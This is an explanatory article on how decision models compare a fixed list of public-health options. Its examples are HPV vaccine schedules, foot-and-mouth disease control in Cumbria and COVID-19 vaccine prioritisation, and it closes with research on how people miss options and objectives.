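# Comparing a fixed list of intervention options: how decision models rank alternatives and measure trade-offs

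## What a comparison of fixed options is

In a comparison of fixed options, analysts list a few things a decision maker could do, estimate the consequences of each, and rank them. Health authorities use this method to choose vaccination programmes, screening schedules and measures against epidemics. It is part of decision analysis, the systematic study of choices under uncertainty. Miksch, Jahn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Why should we apply ABM for decision analysis for infectious diseases?* that the estimates have to come from computer models where trials are missing or impossible. This is often the case for vaccines, because a trial runs for a few years and the deaths a vaccine prevents may be decades away.

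The mathematician Howard Raiffa set out the basic procedure in a 1968 book of lectures. The decision-maker lists the actions and their possible consequences, gives each consequence a probability and a value, and takes the action with the best average value. With Ralph Keeney, he extended it in 1976 to decisions with several conflicting aims. *On the role of data, statistics and decisions in a pandemic* (Jahn, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) still cites that book for comparing health interventions step by step. In medicine, a well-known early account is Milton Weinstein and William Stason's 1977 article on cost-effectiveness analysis, which weighs a treatment's extra cost against the extra health it brings.

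### One dose or two, and at what age

Cervical cancer develops only after a lasting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), which spreads through sex. Vaccines prevent the infection but do not cure it, so programmes target girls who are not yet sexually active. The World Health Organization (WHO) builds its *Guidance for using modelling for immunization decision-making* (2025) around a committee that must advise its government on whether to vaccinate and, if so, whether to do it at age 9–10 or 11–12 and with one dose or two.

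Two ages and two schedules make four programmes, and having no programme is a fifth option. An option is one course of action with its schedule and target group specified, and the five together form the option list. "No programme" is the baseline, the option against which analysts measure the effects of the others. An outcome is a consequence that the study counts, such as cancers, deaths, costs or doses of vaccine.

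The natural layout is a table with a row for each option and a column for each outcome. Bénard, Drolet and colleagues (2023), in *Potential population-level effectiveness of one-dose HPV vaccination*, supply figures for part of such a table. They used a transmission model, in which each person's risk of infection depends on how many others carry the virus, and ran it for India, Nigeria, Uganda and Viet Nam over 100 years. They assumed that 80% of girls would get the vaccine at age 9, that girls aged 10–14 would get it in the first year only, and that two doses would protect fully and for life against the types of HPV in the vaccine. They tried several assumptions about the protection from one dose, and the table shows the results for India under the most and least favourable of these.

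| Option | Cancers averted if one dose protects as well as two | Cancers averted if one dose protects for 20 years | Doses per cancer averted if one dose protects as well as two | Doses per cancer averted if one dose protects for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme (baseline) | 0 | 0 | none given | none given |
| One dose at age 9 | 12.0 million | about 6.4 million | 61 | 114 |
| Two doses at age 9 | 12.0 million | 12.0 million | 121 | 121 |
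| One dose at age 11–12 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Two doses at age 11–12 | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

The 6.4 million cancers averted is a derived figure. The one-dose programme uses half as many doses as the two-dose programme, and dividing that number by 114 doses per cancer averted gives about 6.4 million. The last two rows are empty because Bénard and colleagues modelled routine vaccination at age 9 only. A real committee would have to commission estimates for those rows or drop them.

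How long one dose protects is an unknown fact rather than an option, because the committee cannot choose it. WHO uses "scenario" for both options, such as target ages, and assumptions about unknown facts, so readers of modelling studies have to distinguish the two. *Noninferiority of One HPV Vaccine Dose to Two Doses* (Kreimer, Porras and colleagues, 2026) found that one dose was not inferior to two against infection with HPV 16 or 18, the types behind most cervical cancers. The trial enrolled more than 20,000 girls aged 12 to 16 in Costa Rica, according to *One dose of HPV vaccine as effective as two*, from the US National Institutes of Health. Gavi's *New study validates previous conclusions supporting a single-dose HPV vaccination schedule* reports that follow-up lasted up to five years and that about 90 countries have introduced a single-dose schedule since 2022.

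Five years of good protection fits both the assumption that one dose is as good as two and the 20-year assumption, because in the 20-year case Bénard and colleagues modeled protection as holding for about 15 years and then falling fast. They think an average below 20 years is unlikely because protection did not decline for ten years or more in earlier studies.

Each entry for cancers averted has a direction (whether the option does better or worse than the baseline) and a size (by how much). Both programmes at age 9 avert more cancers than no programme, whichever assumption holds. A trade-off arises when one option does better than another on one outcome and worse on a different one. If one dose protects as well as two, India has no trade-off, because the second dose doubles the vaccine needed and averts no more cancers. If one dose protects for 20 years, the two-dose programme averts about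 5.6 million more cancers but uses about 726 million more doses, or roughly 129 extra doses for each extra cancer averted. Jahn and colleagues describe this ratio of the two differences as the usual way to state a trade-off. They also apply it to school closures in a pandemic, comparing deaths avoided with lost time in education.

The same list can give a different pattern in another country. In Viet Nam, under the 20-year assumption, a one-dose schedule requires 332 doses to avert one cancer and a two-dose schedule requires 234, so two doses do better on both measures, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

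The best age for vaccination can depend on the period over which results are measured. *Optimal human papillomavirus vaccination strategies to prevent cervical cancer* (Drolet, Laprise and colleagues, 2021) compares routine vaccination at 9 with routine vaccination at 14. Cancer rates fall sooner with vaccination at 14, because girls of that age are closer to their first exposure to the virus, but vaccination at 9 does slightly better in the long run. An illustrative WHO graph shows a similar pattern, with 11–12 the better age over 25 years and 9–10 the better age over 100 years. Cancers averted in 25 years and cancers averted in 100 years are therefore separate outcomes, and a committee needs to say which it wants before its table is complete.

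Programmes against different diseases have different health effects, so analysts often convert them into one unit. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. For example, ten years in a state that people value at 0.7 of full health count as seven QALYs. A disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) measures lost health. A year of life lost to early death counts as one DALY, and a year lived with an illness counts as a fraction that depends on the illness's severity. A programme that improves health therefore gains QALYs and averts DALYs.

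### Forecasting, comparing and searching

The model behind such a table could also serve other purposes, such as forecasting, which are judged by different standards. A forecaster wants to predict what will happen, for instance how many intensive-care beds a region will need next month, so the absolute number matters. Jahn and colleagues contrast this with decision analysis, where the analyst compares alternatives fixed in advance and cares about the direction, size and ranking of their effects. They also note that if a government acts on an epidemic forecast, the forecast does not come true, so it was closer to a projection of what would have happened without action.

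In WHO's example of a malaria vaccine, a model can estimate the relative difference in malaria between delivery schedules but cannot give the exact number of cases the vaccine will avert.

The comparison is easier partly because some errors affect every option in the same way. If a model makes HPV spread slightly too fast, it does so with one dose and with two, and much of the error cancels when the analyst compares them. An error that affects only one option remains in the comparison. For example, a wrong guess about how long one dose protects changes the one-dose results but not the two-dose results.

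In a search, unlike a comparison of fixed options, the analyst starts from a range of possible designs, or from a target, and looks for the design that does best or the effect that would be enough. A study by Miksch and colleagues of dengue, a virus that mosquitoes carry, comes close to this. They built an agent-based model (ABM), which simulates every person and every mosquito separately, of a 2010 outbreak in Cebu City in the Philippines. To learn how effective a future control measure would have to be, they varied the number of mosquitoes per person in the rainy season, in five steps from three down to one, rather than comparing named programmes of spraying or trapping. Infections already fell substantially at 2.5 mosquitoes per person, but a health department would still have to find a measure that achieves that ratio.

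A full search over HPV programmes would be much larger. Six possible ages from 9 to 14, one or two doses, girls only or both sexes, and four choices of catch-up campaign give 96 designs, even without varying the interval between doses. Bénard and colleagues ran 400 simulations for each scenario, so simulating all 96 designs the same way would take 38,400 runs per country.

### What fixing the list gains and gives up

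A computer can manage 38,400 runs, but a committee would have a harder time discussing 96 rows. A short list makes the work faster. It also lets everyone see which options the analysts considered and challenge that selection before the results arrive. With a search, an outsider has to understand the algorithm and its limits to know which options it could have found.

A short list also lets people who know the health service remove options it cannot deliver. WHO asks for scenarios that are feasible and relevant to those who will use them, and cites a catch-up campaign that reaches 100% of its target group as a bad example. Drolet and colleagues drew up their strategies with a WHO working group for the same reason. A search can select options the service cannot deliver unless someone writes every practical limit into it as a constraint, and people often overlook important limits.

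A fixed list may leave out the best programme, and ranking the listed options correctly won't reveal the omission. In the title of Drolet and colleagues' paper, "optimal" means the best of the 27 strategies they compared. WHO's five options leave out a strategy that Bénard and colleagues tested, which starts with one dose and switches to two after five years if protection turns out to wane. Even if protection from one dose lasted only 20 years, this strategy would avert 92% to 99% of the cancers that two doses from the start would avert, depending on the country.

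So the result of such a study always has the form "best of those compared, on the outcomes counted". The reason is visible in the mathematics. Write *a* for an option and θ for the unknown state of the world, such as how long one dose protects. A loss function *L*(θ, *a*) gives the harm and cost that follow if the decision maker picks *a* and the world is in state θ. The analyst averages *L* over the plausible values of θ and picks the option with the smallest average:

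best option = the *a* in the list with the lowest average of *L*(θ, *a*)

The minimum is taken only over the listed options, and *L* contains only the outcomes someone chose to include. Jahn and colleagues name this dependence on a comprehensive choice of options and outcomes as the main weakness of decision analysis.

If an analysis leaves out an option, the committee may overlook something better, but adding that option would not change the losses or the order of the existing options. A missing outcome can make the advice wrong even about the options it covered, because adding the outcome changes *L* itself and may reverse the order of any two options.

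### Direction, size and rank

From a finished table, analysts can report the direction of each effect, its size, and the rank of the options. These results are not equally reliable, though people tend to treat them as if they were. A study can be right about one and wrong about another.

Even if two doses rank above one, both could be worse than no programme, and a comparison can rule this out only if it includes no programme as a baseline. A ranking also doesn't show how large the difference between options is. *Global impact and cost-effectiveness of one-dose versus two-dose human papillomavirus vaccination* (Prem, Choi and colleagues, 2023) used three independent transmission models to compare no vaccination, one dose and two doses in 188 countries. With 20 years of protection, one dose averted about 62% of the cancers that two doses averted. This is the median across ten combinations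 of model and country, with results from 46% to 92%.

Two doses consistently ranked above one for preventing cancer, mostly because Prem and colleagues assumed that two doses protect fully and for life and that one dose does less. In the rare cases where a model had one dose averting more cancers at some point in time, they attributed this to chance and set the two equal. The models do add information about how many more cancers two doses prevent.

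An invented example shows how a rank can be right while the sizes are wrong:

- The model's estimate: option A averts 1,000 deaths and option B averts 600.
- What would really happen: option A averts 500 deaths and option B averts 300.

When options differ in cost, ranking them requires roughly accurate estimates of the size of their effects. Suppose every estimate of deaths averted is double the true figure, but A is still better than B. If the two cost the same, the error does no harm. If A costs $4 million more, the estimated cost of each additional death averted is $10,000, but the true cost is $20,000. An authority willing to pay up to $15,000 per additional death averted will choose A when it should choose B.

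A 2026 analysis for Saudi Arabia, *Public Health Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of 2-Dose vs 1-Dose Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, has the same structure. Under its main assumptions, the second dose costs 30,400 riyals for each QALY gained, a figure that economists call an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. If one dose works better than assumed, the ratio rises to 83,200 riyals. The second dose improves health in both cases, but an authority willing to pay up to 50,000 riyals per QALY would buy it only in the first case.

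## Drawing up the list of options

Because nobody can choose an option that nobody has identified, as Keeney (2020) points out in *Creating Alternatives*, work on the list starts before any modelling, in roughly this order:

1. State the decision and who makes it. A health ministry choosing an HPV programme needs a different list from a finance ministry choosing between vaccines and schools.
2. Write down current practice, with the coverage it really achieves. Add "no programme" if stopping is possible, or if the committee wants to know whether the current programme is worth its cost.
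3. List every product the country could buy, including any that will probably arrive soon.
4. Vary the intensity: the number of doses, the age, the interval between doses, and whether to run a catch-up campaign for people already past the routine age.
5. Add measures other than vaccines, such as screening for cervical cancer or bed nets for malaria, and combinations of measures.
6. Remove an option only for a reason that someone writes down.

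The "no programme" option usually includes existing services. For example, a country that screens women for cervical cancer will keep screening them whether or not it vaccinates girls, so the "no programme" option has to include the cost of screening and the cancers it prevents.

Suppose a committee can buy either of two HPV vaccines, A or B. It is considering three schedules (one dose at age 9, two doses at 9, or two doses at 12), and it can run a catch-up campaign or not. Either vaccine can go with any schedule, with or without the campaign, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 programmes. Having no programme adds only one more option, for a total of 13, because without a vaccine there is no schedule or campaign to choose.

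The list grows quickly from there. If the committee can vaccinate boys as well as girls, the 12 programmes become 24. If it can also expand screening, each of the 24 programmes and the "no programme" option comes in two versions, and the list has 50 rows.

### Cutting the list down

Analysts prune a list of that length, and every way of doing so can lose the best option.

The easiest cut to defend removes programmes that the health service cannot deliver or the regulator does not allow. If vaccine B is licensed only for two doses, removing its two one-dose programmes reduces the list from 13 options to 11. But such obstacles can be temporary. In 2022 WHO accepted a single dose of HPV vaccine, although the vaccines' licences did not cover it, and a committee that had permanently excluded one-dose programmes would have missed the change. The written reason for removing an option should therefore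 include what would bring it back.

Analysts can also merge products. If the evidence cannot distinguish the effects of A and B, they can treat the two as one vaccine and choose between them on price, which leaves seven options. Glassman, Cañón and Silverman (2016), in *How to Get Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Right*, accept this when the difference in effect is too small to matter. But the products may still differ on another outcome. Of the two HPV vaccines they mention, Gardasil and Cervarix, only Gardasil also protects against genital warts, so an analyst who merged them after looking only at cancer would miss that benefit.

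A third shortcut is to settle one feature at a time. The team compares A and B with two doses at age 9, tries the winner with the other two schedules, and then adds a catch-up campaign to the best of those. That takes five model runs instead of 12. The shortcut fails when the features interact. Say A does slightly better than B with two doses, but only B keeps its protection after a single dose. The team picks A in the first round and never tests one dose of B, which might protect nearly as well with half as many doses.

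Analysts often list only a few widely spaced ages, such as 9 and 14, and assume that the ages between them would give intermediate results. This is usually reasonable, but it can be wrong if something changes sharply between the listed ages. For example, if many girls leave school at 12, a school programme at 11 may combine a late start with high coverage, and the results for 9 and 14 would not show this.

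Some teams run a quick, simple model first and drop the options that do badly in it. This can rule out good options, depending on what the simple model leaves out. For example, a model without herd protection (the fall in risk for unvaccinated people because fewer others can infect them) will undervalue programmes whose main benefit is to slow transmission, and the team may drop those programmes before running the full model.

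### Options that can go together

Two options are mutually exclusive if choosing one rules out the other. One dose and two doses for the same girls are mutually exclusive, and so are all 13 options on the committee's list. A ranking with a single winner makes sense only when all the options are mutually exclusive.

Options that differ by eligible group often fail this test. For example, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes serious lung infections in babies and old people. An analyst might list "vaccinate pregnant women", which protects their newborns, and "vaccinate people over 75" as separate options and rank them. But a country can do both, as the United Kingdom does, so its health service does not need to know which of the two is best.

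The remedy is to list complete packages: neither group, the first group only, the second group only, and both. If the infection passes between the groups, the analyst also has to run the model for "both" rather than add up the separate results. In an invented example, vaccinating only girls averts 600 cancers, vaccinating only boys averts 300, and vaccinating both averts 750. A committee that treats girls and boys as competing options will choose girls and never consider adding boys. Adding the two figures gives 900, which is too high because vaccinated girls already protect many boys. Once girls are vaccinated, vaccinating boys as well averts another 150 cancers, and the committee still has to decide whether that justifies the cost.

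The number of possible packages doubles with each measure that a country can adopt or refuse independently, so five measures make 32 packages and ten make 1,024. If the measures address unrelated diseases, the analyst can usually draw up a separate list for each disease and link the lists through a shared budget.

Another approach is constrained optimisation, which Mauskopf, Standaert and colleagues (2018) describe in *Economic Analysis of Vaccination Programs*. The analyst puts all the measures, the budget and other limits into one calculation and searches for the mix that produces the most health, rather than comparing fixed options. When the calculation involves a transmission model, analysts generally settle for methods that find a good mix without showing how close it is to the best one.

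### What the guidance asks for

A comparator is the option against which an analyst calculates another option's extra cost and benefit. It can differ from the baseline. For example, an analyst can measure every effect against no programme and still use one dose as the comparator for two doses, because the committee would otherwise buy one dose.

*The International Decision Support Initiative Reference Case for Economic Evaluation* (Wilkinson, Sculpher and colleagues, 2016) is a standard for studies that inform health spending, mainly in poorer countries. One of its eleven principles is that the comparators should reflect the decision policymakers face. If a ministry is choosing between two vaccines, comparing each with no vaccine does not meet this principle.

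Mauskopf and colleagues give more detailed advice, written for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. They want every study to include current levels of prevention and treatment without the new vaccine. They also ask for alternatives that could come up in the near future, such as other schedules and target ages, bed nets, more HPV screening and community work to change health behaviour. In their summary table, however, they ask for other new measures against the disease only if they are part of the policy objective. A vaccine committee with no say over bed nets could therefore leave them out and still follow the advice, even if bed nets were better value for money.

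The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. In its 2025 manual for devices, diagnostics and digital tools, NICE defines relevant comparators as established NHS practice or whatever existing guidance recommends. "No activity" can be a comparator if nothing is done at present. In its main appraisal manual, last updated in March 2026, NICE invites medical colleges and specialist societies to comment on potential comparators, which gives outsiders a chance to point out any that are missing.

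NICE's rule suits an agency deciding whether one new product should be added to current care or replace it. The rule is too narrow for a committee designing a programme, because most of the 13 HPV options would be neither current practice nor recommended by anyone.

### One vaccine against none

Software can also limit the list of options. In 2004 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) launched ProVac, an initiative to help governments do their own economic studies of vaccines. By the end of 2013 it had supported 24 analyses in 16 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its TRIVAC model, for pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines, compared one vaccine with no vaccine. Its CERVIVAC model, for HPV, could also compare a vaccine with screening. Neither model could compare two vaccines for the same disease with each other, so PAHO advised countries to run the model once for each product.

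Glassman and colleagues object that comparing each vaccine with no vaccine can show that both are cost-effective without showing the buyer which to choose. In Argentina, two rotavirus vaccines each looked like very good value compared with no vaccine, although one was both cheaper and more effective than the other. In Paraguay, a published study concluded that two pneumococcal vaccines, PCV10 and PCV13, were cost-effective compared with no vaccination. But the more expensive PCV13 had an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio of $15,696 compared with PCV10, or 6.2 times the country's economic output per person, which exceeded the study's own limit of three times. The study reported this ratio in a table but did not discuss it. The omission did no harm, because Paraguay had already chosen PCV10 in 2012 based on an earlier version of the study.

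Glassman and colleagues say that many models prepared for WHO's and the United States' vaccine advisers have the same form as ProVac's, so the criticism applies to them too. But they say a comparison with nothing is adequate when a country has only one product to consider. They wanted CERVIVAC to cover a manageable six options: neither screening nor vaccination, screening alone, each of the two HPV vaccines alone, and each vaccine with screening. ProVac's planned successor, UNIVAC, was meant to evaluate several vaccines and eventually other measures too.

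Comparing vaccines with non-vaccine measures is harder because the data come from different kinds of study. If analysts cannot make this comparison, Glassman and colleagues want them to state the narrow choice of comparators as a limitation and cite any evidence that an unlisted option may be better value. For pneumonia, for example, some studies suggest that promoting breastfeeding may be more cost-effective than vaccination.

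### What people leave off a list

Listing every combination of vaccine, schedule and campaign covers only the features someone thought of, and experiments suggest that people miss many others.

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his group asked students at the University of Oklahoma to act as student representatives on the campus parking committee and list, with no time limit, any actions that might ease the parking shortage. The researchers pooled the answers, sorted them into distinct ideas and had other people rate each one's quality. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reports that the typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The pooled list had 25 actions of that quality.

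About two in three students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only 7% suggested improving the trolley and bus services, the idea with the highest rating. None of the other top ten ideas occurred to more than 10% of them.

In a follow-up, Gettys's group paid some students up to $1 per action, depending on its quality, and others 50 cents per action regardless of quality. Paying for quality made no difference, and paying for quantity helped only a little. Students in all groups still found two or three good actions. When asked how many good ones they had missed, they typically guessed about three, but the true number was over 20. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues published this research in 1987 as *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

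A vaccine committee has more expertise than these students and more at stake, and it does not need all 25 good ideas if it has the best one. The cut-off for a "good" action was also arbitrary, though Gettys found a similar shortfall when experts rated the actions. For a committee, the students' overconfidence is more worrying than the shortfall, because people who believe their list is nearly complete have little reason to keep looking.

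Meetings may not help much either. Pairs of students who discussed the parking problem did no better than one person alone, but the pooled lists of two people who had worked separately were better. A committee could easily do the same by asking each member for a written list before the first meeting.

Once a list exists, its gaps are hard to see. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram put about 8 failures in every 100 under "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. They should have put about 47 under "all other problems" to account for the missing branches, but they put only 14 there. Experienced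 mechanics did better but still allowed far too little for the missing branches.

Later work points to memory as the main reason. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that people underweight causes that do not come easily to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belongs to made the problem worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirms that knowledge of the subject reduces the error but does not remove it.

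These experiments concern causes of failure, not programmes to choose from, so they apply to option lists only by analogy. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a committee looking at a table of five programmes will notice that a sixth is missing, or that a row marked "other options" will prompt it to look for one.

A more promising approach is to prompt people with their own objectives. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were on average as good as those they identified. In the other four, prompting people with their objectives increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives they created.

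An HPV committee could take its objectives one at a time and ask what would best serve each. Preventing cancer in women who already carry the virus leads to screening. Reaching girls who are not in school leads to village clinics, and not paying for doses that turn out to be unnecessary leads back to the plan of switching from one dose to two only if protection wanes. Pairing each vaccine with each schedule would not produce any of these options. The method depends on starting with the right objectives, and people overlook objectives as well as options.

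## Choosing the outcomes and the measure of success

An HPV committee might want high coverage, fewer infections, fewer cancers and good value for money. Coverage is useful because it prevents infections, and preventing infections is useful mainly because it prevents cancers, so if the committee gives each aim its own column in the table, it will count some benefits more than once.

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney calls an objective fundamental if people want it for its own sake, such as life and health. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve a fundamental one. In his example of an oil pipeline, following safety procedures leads to sound construction, which reduces accidents and therefore deaths and environmental damage. Deaths and environmental damage belong in the comparison, but scoring the options on safety procedures as well would count the same effects twice.

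Suppose a school vaccination programme reaches 90% of girls and averts 1,000 cancers. A clinic programme at the same cost reaches 75% but averts 1,050, because more of its girls come back for the second dose. If averting cancers is the only goal, the clinic programme is better. A committee that also awards points for coverage may pick the school programme, even though the cancer figures already include the benefit of coverage.

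Keeney tells the two types apart by asking why anyone cares about each objective. The answer can differ between people. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of education, where one student wants knowledge for its own sake and another wants it only for a higher salary. Similarly, a committee member who thinks every girl has a right to the vaccine would treat coverage as a fundamental objective, and would be right to want a column for it.

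Means objectives are still useful because they suggest new options and can stand in for outcomes that take too long to observe. The Costa Rican trial of one HPV dose counted infections for this reason. But people can forget what the substitute is for. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, people who set air pollution standards have usually focused on parts per million of each pollutant, while the public also cares about health, visibility and jobs.

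*Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control* (Probert, Shea and colleagues, 2016) takes two more types of objective from Keeney's work. Strategic objectives set an organisation's general direction, like a mission statement, and are too broad to use for ranking options. Process objectives concern how people make the decision, for example by keeping the public informed, and do not directly affect which option is best. Probert and colleagues also warn against treating learning as an end in itself during an outbreak. Research on how fast a disease spreads is worth the time only if the answer could lead to better control.

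### From an objective to a number

"Keep the outbreak short" is a fundamental objective for many people, but before an analyst can rank options by it, they have to choose a quantity to measure, such as the number of days from the first reported case to the last infected animal. Many epidemic models include chance, so each run gives a different number of days, and the analyst also has to choose a statistic to summarise the runs.

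In the following invented example, a model simulates ten outbreaks under each of two options. The costs, in millions of pounds, are:

- Option X: 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 40, 60
- Option Y: 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10

| Statistic | Option X | Option Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle of the range of runs) | 3 | 8 | X |
| Mean (the average) | 12.3 | 8 | Y |
| 90th percentile (nine runs in ten cost no more than this) | 40 | 10 | Y |
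| Variance (how widely the runs are spread) | 376 | 2 | Y |
| Chance of costing more than 20 | 20% | 0% | Y |
| Chance of costing more than 5 | 20% | 100% | X |

The median is not affected by how bad the worst outbreaks are. If the two expensive runs under X had cost 400 and 600, its median would still be 3. The mean counts those runs in proportion to their size, which suits a government that faces many such risks and can absorb a bad year. A government that could not cope with a cost of 40 has reason to look at the 90th percentile instead.

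Variance is a poor basis for ranking on its own, because an option that always costs 100 has zero variance. The chance of exceeding a limit depends heavily on the limit, as the last two rows show. This measure also counts a cost just above the limit as a complete failure and a cost just below it as a complete success, a drawback that Probert and colleagues acknowledge. It makes most sense when something changes at the limit, such as a hospital running out of beds.

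### Foot-and-mouth disease in Cumbria

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. When a country detects it, other countries stop buying its animals and meat, so governments try to stamp it out quickly, usually by killing herds. Probert and colleagues simulated an outbreak among 7,837 farms laid out like those of Cumbria, in north-west England, with ten farms infected when control began. They used five models from separate teams, anonymised as A to E.

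The teams compared seven control actions, all of which included banning livestock movement and culling infected farms. They ran each action 100 times in each model except model B, which had 99 runs per action and could not simulate ring culling. Culling teams could clear at most 50 farms a day, and vaccinators could treat 10,000 animals a day, all of them cattle.

| Action | What it adds to culling infected farms | Median cost in model D |
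|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate to live, 3 km | Vaccinate cattle within 3 km of each infected farm and let them live | £2.96 million |
| Vaccinate to live, 10 km | The same within 10 km | £2.97 million |
| Infected farms only | Nothing | £4.68 million |
| Ring culling | Cull every farm within 3 km | £5.47 million |
| Dangerous contacts | Cull farms that tracing shows to be at risk | £6.06 million |
| Vaccinate to kill, 3 km | Vaccinate cattle within 3 km and kill them later | £28.85 million |
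| Vaccinate to kill, 10 km | The same within 10 km | £125.51 million |

Probert and colleagues used three metrics, which were cost, the duration of the outbreak and the number of animals culled. Cost consisted of compensation for culled animals (£1,000 for a cow and £100 for a sheep) and £1 for each dose of vaccine. For each metric, they ranked the actions by five statistics, which were the mean, the median, the variance, the 90th percentile and the chance of exceeding a limit, such as £20 million or 50 days. This gave 15 ways to define success.

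The 10 km vaccinate-to-kill policy costs 42 times as much as the cheapest action because every vaccinated cow eventually costs £1,000 in compensation. The gap of about £122.5 million between the two 10 km policies corresponds to compensation for roughly 123,000 cattle. Yet the vaccinate-to-kill policy ranks well on median duration, so a minister who wants the outbreak over quickly could reasonably favour it, even though it would rank last if the aim were to limit compensation.

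Vaccinating to kill ranks well on duration, but killing the vaccinated cattle does not improve that rank. Probert and colleagues counted an outbreak as over when no infected or exposed animals remained, whether or not vaccinated cattle were killed afterwards. Vaccinating to live within 10 km therefore does just as well on duration, and it also performs well on the other two metrics, in all five models and by every statistic. On these figures, there is no reason to kill the vaccinated cattle.

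The main benefit of killing vaccinated animals is that trade rules generally let a country export again sooner. Probert and colleagues included neither the losses from lost exports nor the time needed to regain access to markets, although they say these losses can make up most of the economic damage in a country whose livestock industry depends on exports. Their cost metric therefore counts the killing in vaccinate-to-kill policies as a cost but leaves out its main benefit. It also omits the cost of carrying out each action and of vaccine that the government orders but does not use.

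The choice of statistic matters most for the policy of culling infected farms only. This policy ranks well on mean and median cost because it never kills animals on farms where nobody has found the disease, which saves a lot of compensation if the infection stays local. But some farms are infected before anyone notices, and in an unlucky run the disease spreads from them faster than the teams can respond. In every model except A, the policy ranks poorly on the statistics that reflect these very large outbreaks. It also does badly on duration. In model B, its outbreaks lasted 394 days on average, the longest of any policy, compared with 114 days for vaccinating within 10 km.

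In these simulations, the mean and the median gave similar rankings of the actions, as did the variance and the 90th percentile. A minister would therefore have needed only to say whether the typical outbreak or the rare disaster mattered more, without choosing among five statistics or knowing what a percentile is.

Adding a metric can also settle a choice that looks close. In four of the five models, culling dangerous contacts gave outbreaks about as short, on average, as vaccinating to live within 10 km, but it killed more animals. Someone who cares only about duration might still prefer culling because it avoids the work of vaccinating, but someone who objects to killing healthy animals would not. Probert and colleagues say that limiting the number culled is generally not a fundamental objective of outbreak control, although public concern about animal welfare after Britain's 2001 epidemic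 led to more serious discussion of vaccination. If animal deaths matter only because of the compensation owed for them, a committee that counts both culled animals and cost counts the same loss twice.

### Fewer deaths or fewer infections

A similar conflict arose in the winter of 2020–21, when the first COVID-19 vaccines were scarce and governments had to decide who should get them after front-line health workers. They could vaccinate the people most likely to die, or vaccinate the people who spread the virus most and so protect everyone else indirectly.

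Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021), in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, compared five vaccination strategies: people under 20 first, adults aged 20–49 first, all adults first, people over 60 first, or no priority by age. They simulated a year of the epidemic with a transmission model that divided the population by age. In the main analysis, they assumed that the vaccine was 90% effective and blocked transmission, that 0.2% of the population got it each day, and that at most 70% of any age group accepted it.

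The best vaccination order for preventing deaths depended on the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Vaccinating people over 60 first prevented the most deaths when R₀ was 1.3 or more, but starting with ages 20–49 was better when R₀ was 1.2 or less, which represented a country with strong measures against the virus. Vaccinating the people who spread the virus can do a lot to keep it from reaching older people in a slow epidemic, but in a fast one, too many older people catch it before that protection builds up.

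Bubar and colleagues found that vaccinating ages 20–49 first prevented the most infections at every R₀ they tried, from 1.1 to 2.0. So at an R₀ of 1.5, a government trying to minimize deaths would have vaccinated different people first than one trying to minimize infections, even if both agreed on the facts about the virus and the vaccine.

These results came with conditions:

- If the vaccine blocked no more than half of transmission, starting with people over 60 prevented the most deaths even at an R₀ of 1.15.
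- At the same R₀, all adults or people over 60 became the better first group for preventing deaths if at least 0.3% of the population got the vaccine each day and there was enough for a quarter of the population.
- At an R₀ of 1.5, a very fast rollout of at least 0.75% a day could shift the advice on deaths the other way, from people over 60 to all adults or ages 20–49.
- If children were as easy to infect as adults, which Bubar and colleagues thought unlikely, vaccinating people under 20 first prevented more infections than starting with ages 20–49.

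The decision was easier than the changes of rank suggest. Where starting with younger adults prevented more deaths, its advantage was small, so a government that wanted to minimise deaths could have started with people over 60 everywhere and prevented almost as many. Bubar and colleagues also counted years of life lost, which gives more weight to the death of a younger person. At an R₀ of 1.5, starting with people over 60 nearly always did best on that measure too, because the risk of dying from the infection rose so steeply with age.

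The model already includes the deaths that vaccinated people prevent by not infecting others, so the government has reason to count infections separately only if it also cares about long illness, lost work or crowded hospitals. Even then, it would do better to count those directly if the data allow. Bubar and colleagues did not model hospital admissions or economic costs, though they say their method could include them.

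### Objectives that people forget

A committee has to think of its objectives before it can sort them, and people are about as bad at thinking of objectives as they are at thinking of options. Bond and colleagues asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision about their own lives. They then showed the students a master list of about 30 possible objectives and asked them to tick the relevant ones and match those to the objectives they had written down.

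| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives they had written down | Relevant objectives they only recognised on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of business school | 62 full-time students | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choice of business school | 70 executive students | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choice of summer internship | 28 students | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The students missed more than half of their relevant objectives in each study. They did no better in the third study, even though they were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it.

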